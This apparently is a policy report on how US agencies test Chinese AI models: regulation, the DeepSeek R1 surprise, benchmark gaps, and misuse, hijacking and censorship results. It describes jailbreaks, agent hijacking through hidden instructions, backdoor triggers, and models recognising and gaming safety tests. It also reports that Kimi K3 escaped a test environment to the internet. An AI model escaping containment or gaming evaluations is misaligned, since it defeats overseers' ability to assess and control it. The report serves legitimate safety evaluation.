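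Ma quotes Liu Wei, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who says that American warnings about Chinese open models treat security as a tool and apply zero-sum logic to risks that all of humanity shares. Another expert Ma quotes, named only as Zhang, accepts that the risks deserve serious attention but objects to using security to "push for technological blockades and cement a dominant position". Zhang says real cooperation has to rest on equality and mutual trust.

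By that standard, a CAISI agreement is unequal. The Chinese company would give its unreleased model to an American agency in whose remit Chinese systems are termed "adversary" systems, and no American company would give a Chinese agency anything in return. The U.S. government's closeness to its own AI companies makes this worse because, as the Asia Society analysts observe, it reinforces Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the American national-security state. Letting a Chinese body test American models too would easily answer the complaint in principle, but few people in Washington would agree to it.

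Moonshot also has commercial reasons not to take part, which would remain even if both governments removed every legal obstacle. It can expect none of the benefits that attract American developers, such as federal contracts or a say in the rules. It would also be sending its model to the department that helps decide who goes on the Entity List. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and early access might give investigators more evidence.

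### What developers file with Chinese regulators

Chinese developers are used to showing their models to their own government before release. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Asia Society analysts call this filing system the primary clearance mechanism for such services, and the U.S. government has no equivalent.

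A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. When testers sample these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer must also prepare a separate set of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

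According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, the Communist Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the regulator's tests. A model could pass them all and still be very good at hacking into a bank's computer systems. The 2023 rules also exempt companies from the process for any model they don't offer to the public in China, such as one they use only internally.

Chinese authorities are paying more attention to other dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In July 2026 a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a national safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover 31 risks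 in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 standard. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will include attempts to jailbreak a model, but none of the six dimensions directly measures how much a model could help a skilled attacker.

### What they publish

The public sees very little of this testing. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, gives the results:

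| Safety information SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result matching the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine in the second row are among the 31 in the first. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor versions, for which a separate safety report might be too much to expect. A count of flagship models alone would be more informative. Even so, nine results in almost six years is very few, and an outsider looking for information on a model's dangers on the day it came out would usually have found nothing from its developer.

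The companies may have run tests that they did not publish, and some unpublished tests certainly exist. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's and two of DeepSeek's. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models but that the institute anonymises most of the results. Foreign governments therefore often can't tell which models did badly, although CAICT knows.

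DeepSeek has recently said more about its own process. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers for unreleased models, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how they work. DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones in each of the four areas:

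- L1 means that the model is less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release it after the applicable safety tests.
- L2 means that it equals or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the best models available only through controlled channels such as an API. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3 means that it matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

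Before DeepSeek releases the weights of any model, it tests the model without the safeguards of its online service, because people who download the weights will not get them. This is a sensible precaution and is similar to CAISI's practice with American models.

A weakness of the tiers is that they measure a model against its competitors, so the same dangerous skill can drop from L2 to L1 once another company publishes a stronger open model. The ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from DeepSeek's management and teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 adds that it is unclear whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

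### Arrangements short of an agreement

A third country, such as Singapore, could test the model. Moonshot might find it easier to send an unreleased Kimi there than to Washington. Singapore belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the United States and nine other governments share testing methods, so CAISI could interpret Singapore's results. The UK AISI has more experience, but it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the U.S. government, and a Chinese company might see little difference between the two.

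Beijing might prefer the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish, but Washington would be unlikely to rely on its findings. Chinese export rules would apply to a transfer to Singapore as much as to one to the United States, though the transfer to Singapore would do less political damage at home. CAISI would get a summary of the results and have little chance to run classified tests or investigate a surprising answer.

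Contact between researchers is easier to arrange. China's obvious counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two people connected with it, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, have already signed joint statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI.

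People inside the Chinese companies follow Western work too. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher who trains AI agents at a Chinese lab said the team looked partly to METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, for guidance on safety. Such contacts could help the two sides agree on what to test for, and could give CAISI someone to call about a worrying result. But none of these researchers can promise CAISI access to another company's unreleased model. Another member of CnAISDA, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, so detailed technical exchanges with it would face the same licensing problem as exchanges with Zhipu.

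Moonshot could also keep the model, run an agreed set of public tests before release, and send CAISI only the scores. No weights would leave China early, and CAISI would not have to reveal a secret test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already shown that the two countries' safety tests can overlap. An English-language paper from the laboratory examined Chinese and Western models for similar hazards and did not count politically sensitive information among them.

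For an open-weight model, CAISI would have to rely on the scores Moonshot reported only until the company published the weights. CAISI could then run the same tests and compare the results, so a company that had reported false scores would risk exposure within days. The check would fail if the developer published a weaker version than the one it had tested or, as MiniMax has done, kept some capabilities for selected customers.

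Honest results can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro reasoned that the scenario was probably fictional. Such awareness is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of whether it can write a working exploit, although a model could also hide what it can do.

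Sharing test results requires the least of everyone, and DeepSeek is the most obvious company to try it because its new policy already requires tests before release. It could publish its next model's scores and assigned tier alongside the weights, without signing anything with the U.S. government.

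## DeepSeek R1, January 2025: how a Chinese model surprised Washington

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, only the previous September. DeepSeek reported that R1 beat o1 on several benchmarks.

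Within a week, DeepSeek's free chatbot had become the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Investors had heard that DeepSeek matched American models for far less money, and wondered whether AI companies would still need so many chips.

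### What was already public

DeepSeek was less obscure than its sudden fame suggested. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them major technology firms. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer and runs DeepSeek, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 how the collection had grown from a single chip. He also said DeepSeek had the computing power and budget to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

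DeepSeek also explained its methods. Its papers on two earlier models, V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December, described ways to get more performance out of the same compute. One of these methods, mixture of experts, uses only some of the model's weights for each piece of text. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025). R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek had put an early version of R1 on its chat site in November 2024 and promised to publish the weights.

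Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, before R1 came out (*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief). After the release, three Republican senators asked the Defense Department what it had done about staff who connected work devices to Chinese servers through the app (Budd, Schmitt and Tuberville, 2025). The senators were right to worry about network security, but those employees may also have been among the first officials to see how good DeepSeek's models were.

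### What officials expected

OpenAI briefed senior officials before it released its first reasoning model, according to Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with military and intelligence agencies. She said at a conference in June 2025 that the officials included some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, and that OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

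So OpenAI had the timing right, but Mulligan said it did not expect the first lab to catch up to be Chinese. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave Congress a longer estimate of the gap, about eight months, in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025). Fist compared when V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished training, whereas Mulligan was talking about reasoning models. Either way, officials who took "ahead of the competition" to mean "ahead of Google" would have had no reason to prepare for R1.

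The first reaction in Congress was disbelief. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked that week, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Senator John Cornyn passed on a suggestion that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Anyone could download R1 and test it, and researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. But the government had no quick assessment of its own. Fist complained that the government's initial reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's analysis, and CAISI did not publish its test of R1 until months later.

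Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has since admitted to a wider weakness. He told The Washington Times (2025) in July that the agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. Senator Warner similarly complained in December 2025 that the agencies concentrate too much on foreign governments and militaries, and had seriously expanded their spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the past two to three years. He gave the example of an advanced chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Newsio's *‘Terrifying’* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We got caught off guard with the SMIC six-nanometer chip."

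Senators had told the intelligence agencies in April 2021 to watch China's progress in a range of technologies, according to Roll Call's *Senators press spy agencies to focus on China’s technological advances* (2021). An analyst may have written a warning about DeepSeek, but outsiders cannot know because most of the agencies' work is classified, as the Cipher Brief article acknowledges. But senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, so any such warning either did not reach them or did not persuade them.

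### Whether DeepSeek mattered

Open sources were enough to show that DeepSeek was a serious company. IAPS notes that some of them discussed its significance months before it became famous in the United States. The Cipher Brief article argues that U.S. intelligence missed the signals: admiring profiles in the Chinese press from 2023, articles by SemiAnalysis, a "massive" new office, and a headquarters in Hangzhou, which reimburses AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for compute.

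Several of these clues would have seemed weaker at the time than they do in hindsight. The office measured only 1,950 square metres, and Hangzhou has many other technology companies, including Alibaba. High-Flyer's chips were a much better clue. An analyst who listed the Chinese companies with 10,000 A100s in 2022 would have found four familiar names and a hedge fund, and would have had an obvious reason to find out why the hedge fund wanted the chips.

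CSIS puts less weight on missed clues. It argues that costs had long been falling, so someone was bound to produce a model like R1, and the only surprise was that the developer was Chinese. It cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as productive each year. The government also had reason to expect Chinese labs to be well equipped. Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 the Biden administration knew Nvidia was legally selling China chips almost as good as the banned ones. The administration did not stop the sales until October 2023.

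On this view, the evidence was available but policymakers weren't ready for it. Writing about strategic surprise, the Hoover Institution (2026) describes how leaders absorbed in current events neglect unlikely dangers, and how organisational barriers keep scattered information from reaching the right person. A new administration took office on the day R1 was released, which probably made the problem worse.

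The explanation that officials overlooked public information fits the evidence better, since DeepSeek's papers were available and at least one specialist firm was writing about the company. But officials' lack of technical training can't be the only reason, because R1 also surprised OpenAI, whose researchers could read the papers. Even a better-informed government would have had to question the assumption, common among American experts, that Chinese labs would follow rather than compete.

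### When the model would arrive

Open sources could have given a rough warning that R1 was coming. The November preview showed that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model, and V3 showed that it had a strong base to build on. A specialist who tried both in December could reasonably have told the White House to expect a Chinese rival to o1 within months.

The public evidence did not reveal the release date or how good the finished model would be. Only DeepSeek knew, and perhaps not until shortly before the release. Knowing the exact day might have helped officials prepare a statement, but a rough estimate a month ahead would have given them most of the benefit.

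### How DeepSeek made it

Public information was weakest on the model's cost, chips and training data. DeepSeek's V3 paper reports 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the export rules of the time. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure that alarmed investors.

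The figure covers only one training run. It leaves out the price of the chips, salaries and earlier experiments, including failed ones. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much. Both numbers could be right, because the smaller is the cost of renting chips for two months and the larger is the cost of owning all the servers.

The training run was also small. If an H800 runs about as fast as the H100 in the earlier example, training V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A government that looked only for the largest training runs would have missed it.

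Whether DeepSeek used only H800s is harder to establish. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 but could never legally sell H100s there, so DeepSeek would have had a motive to hide any H100s it used. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, said the company had at least 10,000 H100s. The analyst Ben Thompson supported DeepSeek's account, pointing out that many of its engineering choices make sense for chips with slow connections between them, which is the H800's main limitation. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone, but not as evidence that it had no other chips.

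According to the Congressional Research Service, DeepSeek did not release its training code or its full training data. Researchers who repeat its methods can therefore confirm that they work, but cannot learn what text DeepSeek trained on or how much it spent. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concluded that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models, but this cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the published weights.

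### What spies could add

Secret intelligence has the most to offer on these questions. An informant at DeepSeek could have described the failed experiments, the true number of chips and the plans for the next model. Intercepted messages between chip dealers might have shown whether banned H100s were reaching the company. Fortune (2023) writes that spy agencies have unique powers to get into global communications and recruit agents, and reading public sources would not replace those powers.

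Those powers have worked well against governments. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States correctly warned that it would. But preparing an invasion takes months and involves many soldiers, vehicles and messages. At an AI company, a small team may know the important facts and can finish a new version of a model within weeks. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 less than a month apart. Its technical staff had trained almost entirely in China, according to CSIS, so they probably had fewer former classmates and colleagues abroad who might know what they were working on.

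An agency also has to choose whom to spy on, and for a start-up that choice depends largely on open sources. Someone must first read the papers and decide that the company deserves an informant or an interception order. The 2023 Fortune article describes how Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed the agencies' handling of the pandemic. They found little sign that the most sophisticated secret collection had produced information policymakers could use, and called for better use of open material.

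Few people in government are qualified to do that reading for AI. Fist told Congress that the people who build and test the most capable models are almost all outside government, and often in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. Age is a crude measure of skill, but the government's lack of people who have trained a large model is a problem. Analysts can't easily ask American companies instead. According to the Cipher Brief article, the agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection", which requires rigorous review.

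Secret findings are also hard to share. The House Homeland Security Committee put part of its November 2026 report on Chinese models in a classified annex. A hospital or bank deciding whether to use one of those models can read the public findings but not the annex, and outside experts cannot check the evidence in it. Sharing with allies has also become harder. Warner said in December 2025 that Britain, the Netherlands and France had publicly said they were reluctant to give intelligence to the United States because they feared the administration might be politicising it.

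Open sources avoid these secrecy problems, but developers decide what to publish. If DeepSeek had stopped publishing papers after V2, outsiders would have had far less to read.

### Proposals and what has come of them

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published six months after R1, assigned the job of monitoring foreign frontier projects jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. A law firm's summary, Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, oddly lists the item under AI adoption. Because the five bodies share the job, each could easily leave it to the others.

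The science office oversees the overall plan, and the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on its progress in January 2026. The agencies keep secret how much new intelligence they have collected, so the public can see only indirect signs, such as the CIA's briefings for American AI companies. In those briefings, the government gives information to the companies. The Cipher Brief article called for more information to go the other way, with agencies regularly asking companies and universities what a foreign advance means.

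The March 2026 edition of the intelligence community's annual threat assessment gives AI far more space than the previous two and calls China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment attributes China's progress to talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. This is useful background for Congress, but it would not have helped anyone identify DeepSeek.

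Congress has acted more clearly on using Chinese models than on studying them. A defence authorisation act bars the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, The Cipher Brief reports. The ban protects government systems but doesn't help officials see the next R1 coming. Sen. Mark Warner has said that the Senate Intelligence Committee's authorisation bills of the past three years contained proposals like those in Trump's June 2026 executive order (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order*, 2026). That order deals with access to models whose developers volunteer, so it would not have covered DeepSeek.

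Others have proposed new organisations. Nine months before R1, *Intelligence Innovation* (2024), from SCSP, a think tank that works on technology competition, recommended a dedicated open-source intelligence body and a partnership to give the agencies commercial data. The Cipher Brief article proposes turning an existing office under the Director of National Intelligence into a centre for economic and technological intelligence, and giving security clearances to more export-control staff. A new centre could direct more spying at technology companies, but it would face the same shortage of people who understand the technology.

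To address that shortage, Fist proposes a small team, possibly at NIST, of people who have worked on frontier models. They would use published research, code, weights and intelligence reports to predict what unreleased foreign models will be able to do. The team could have tried DeepSeek's preview in November 2024 and read the V3 paper in December, which would have cost very little. CAISI is the obvious place for it, since it already tests Chinese models and has contacts in the intelligence agencies and American labs. The government would have to compete with those labs for staff, and the team's predictions would sometimes be wrong. The team would also need someone senior enough to take its warnings to the White House.

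## Government tests of Chinese models after release, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI already tests Chinese models once their weights are public, which is part of the job Fist described. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five evaluations of Chinese models, the last jointly with the UK AISI.

### How CAISI tests a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and loaded them onto its own cloud servers. It used Zhipu's recommended settings and a compressed version of the weights, because Zhipu seems to serve that version to customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated one science test and one mathematics test for which Zhipu had published results, and it reproduced the company's scores.

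Small details can change a test result. Zhipu supplies a prompt that tells GLM-5.2 how to format its answers to mathematics problems. The model scored 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a tester who overlooked it would have underrated the model.

Some tests are lists of questions. In others, the model works as an agent, which means it gets a task and some software tools and keeps going until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens (short pieces of text). CAISI gives the models it compares the same budget so that none does better merely by working longer.

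When CAISI runs the model on its own servers, Zhipu cannot see the questions, filter the answers, or switch to a newer model during the test, as it could if CAISI used Zhipu's API. But the results cover only the model itself, and Zhipu's online service may add filters. CAISI warns that tests of the API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

CAISI has to test closed American models through APIs. When it measures their capabilities, it uses versions without the outer filters that ordinary customers face, but it leaves in place the refusals each model learned in training.

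The joint test of Kimi K3 was unusual because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The two institutes must have used a hosted copy, and they say "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests. If that copy ran on Moonshot's servers, the company could have seen the test questions.

### The published results

In the table, the GPT models and gpt-oss (an open-weight model) come from OpenAI, and Opus and Mythos come from Anthropic.

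| Published | Chinese model | American models compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | DeepSeek behind on almost every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model yet, but a modest advance on V3.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
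| 17 July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with a six-month-old American model overall, and a four-month-old one in cyber |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The most cyber-capable American models | Well behind in cyber, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap between American and DeepSeek models was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use.

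Two months later, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking had improved unevenly on V3.1. It scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark, against 36.7% for V3.1, but both scored 40% on another. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 in one mathematics competition.

The evaluation of V4 Pro shows why a government would want its own tests. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it included tests whose questions are not public. Public questions circulate on the web, so a developer can train on them even by accident. The gap between the two results could have arisen without cheating, since any company prefers to publish the tests on which its model does well.

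Zhipu was similarly optimistic about GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a secret test that CAISI wrote.

CAISI's scores for three of the models, rounded here, show how much the gap varies with the task:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
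| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve 30 advanced school mathematics problems | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39% |

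*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied on two tests. In one of them, ExploitBench, the model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, had given that model 21%, so a difference of two or three points probably means little. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

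The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no human defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route through. Kimi K3 could therefore probably attack a small, badly protected company once somebody had got it into the network, but the result is little evidence of how it would do against a large bank.

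Zhipu announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in mid-August. NIST has since identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The American developer whose finding the committee cites, which competes with Zhipu, went further and compared the model's ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview. NIST's ranking supports the view that Zhipu had overtaken Moonshot, but does not by itself confirm that Zhipu had caught up with Mythos Preview.

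### From test scores to months

CAISI calculates a gap in months by first giving each model a single score. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

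A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

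CAISI then looks for an older American model with about the same score and counts the months between the two release dates. For V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

The estimated gap depends heavily on which tests go into the score. CAISI gives each subject area equal weight, so near-parity in mathematics partly offsets a large deficit in hacking. Tests are also poor at distinguishing the best models when those models score close to 100%. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked at cyber skills alone and reached different figures. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed American model released five months earlier, but on the simulated company network it fell short of one that was seven months older. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven on the network. UK AISI had measured gaps of six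 to ten months for most of 2025, so open models seem to be catching up in cyber, though it tested only two of them in 2026.

Release dates can distort the figure too. If an American company finishes a model and holds it back for three months, the measured gap shrinks by three months although nothing has changed in China. The figure also gives only the age of the American model that a Chinese model has already matched. Matching today's best American model may take a different amount of time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that the UK AISI had seen, and it cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. If the American developer is right about Zhipu, at least one open model made a similar jump in exploit-building about five months later.

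This helps explain why published estimates disagree. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in August of a possible lag of three to six months. In November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reports the gap as a percentage, at a record low of about 3%. A 3% gap and a lag of several months can both be correct, because the last few points on a benchmark may take months to gain.

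*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that officials should worry less about how far a Chinese model trails and more about what it can do. This is right for most purposes. An electricity company needs to know that anyone can download a model capable of attacking a weakly defended network, and knowing that American models are better at it doesn't help. But defenders can still use the lag in months to estimate roughly how long they have between a new attack skill's first appearance in a closed American model and its arrival in a model without enforceable safeguards.

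### Harmful requests, hijacking and censorship

In the 2025 tests, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on it with 30 malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of the requests even under the most effective jailbreak. But when CAISI asked it to build exploits without mentioning any criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

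These comparisons are slightly unequal. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the American models ran with their outer filters on, as they would for a paying customer, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would on a user's own computer. This is fair for a company choosing between them, but it doesn't show whether Zhipu trained its model less carefully.

Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The cyber scores are a better guide to what a competent criminal could do.

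Agent hijacking is a risk to the user. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website, hoping that the agent will obey them. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords, all in a simulation. Yet none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed American ones. Just Security's description of susceptibility to hidden instructions as a weakness of Chinese models in general looks too broad after the GLM-5.2 results, though it was a reasonable reading of the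 DeepSeek ones.

CAISI measures censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points the answers support. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking supported about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model and relatively uncensored in English, which fits poorly with the claim by CNAS and Just Security that alignment with the party is deepening with every new model.

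CAISI's three evaluations of 2026 contain no censorship results, but private testers have supplied some. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), written for the testing company Vals AI, reports mixed results from hundreds of questions put to Chinese and other models in several languages. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, answered yes and cited evidence from the United Nations and others. A buyer would need to test the particular model in the language the buyer's customers use.

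### What the tests cannot reveal

A model's answers are poor evidence of what it trained on. DeepSeek has said that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated data in the last phase of V3's pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company's disclosure does not separate pages it collected itself from existing datasets. If V3 sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, either deliberate or accidental copying could explain it, and a benchmark score cannot show which occurred.

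Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 requests, a tester who tries 1,000 ordinary requests has a 99% chance of never seeing it. A deliberate backdoor would be even harder to find, because a developer could train the model to misbehave only after a particular phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to type it. CAISI's remit includes backdoors, but it has published no findings about them in Chinese models.

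The security firm CrowdStrike found a milder example in DeepSeek R1. When a request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the likelihood of severe security flaws in the resulting code rose by as much as half, according to Just Security. An ordinary coding test would probably miss this effect because it would not mention those subjects. The flaws may be an accidental result of political training rather than sabotage, but they put a company that uses the code at risk in either case.

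Chow reported that Chinese models, like American ones, increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which also makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

An evaluation covers one version of a model, but anyone with the weights can make another, and the developer may do so quickly. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so its improvement in cyber capabilities came from later training. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, so the report, though accurate, no longer covered Zhipu's best model.

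People can discover new behaviour in a model even if its weights stay the same. Khanna writes that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from an outside researcher's test environment and reached the open internet. The July assessment had measured how well the model attacked targets the testers gave it, which is different from whether it would break out of a test without being told to.

### Whether Chinese developers have much stronger private models

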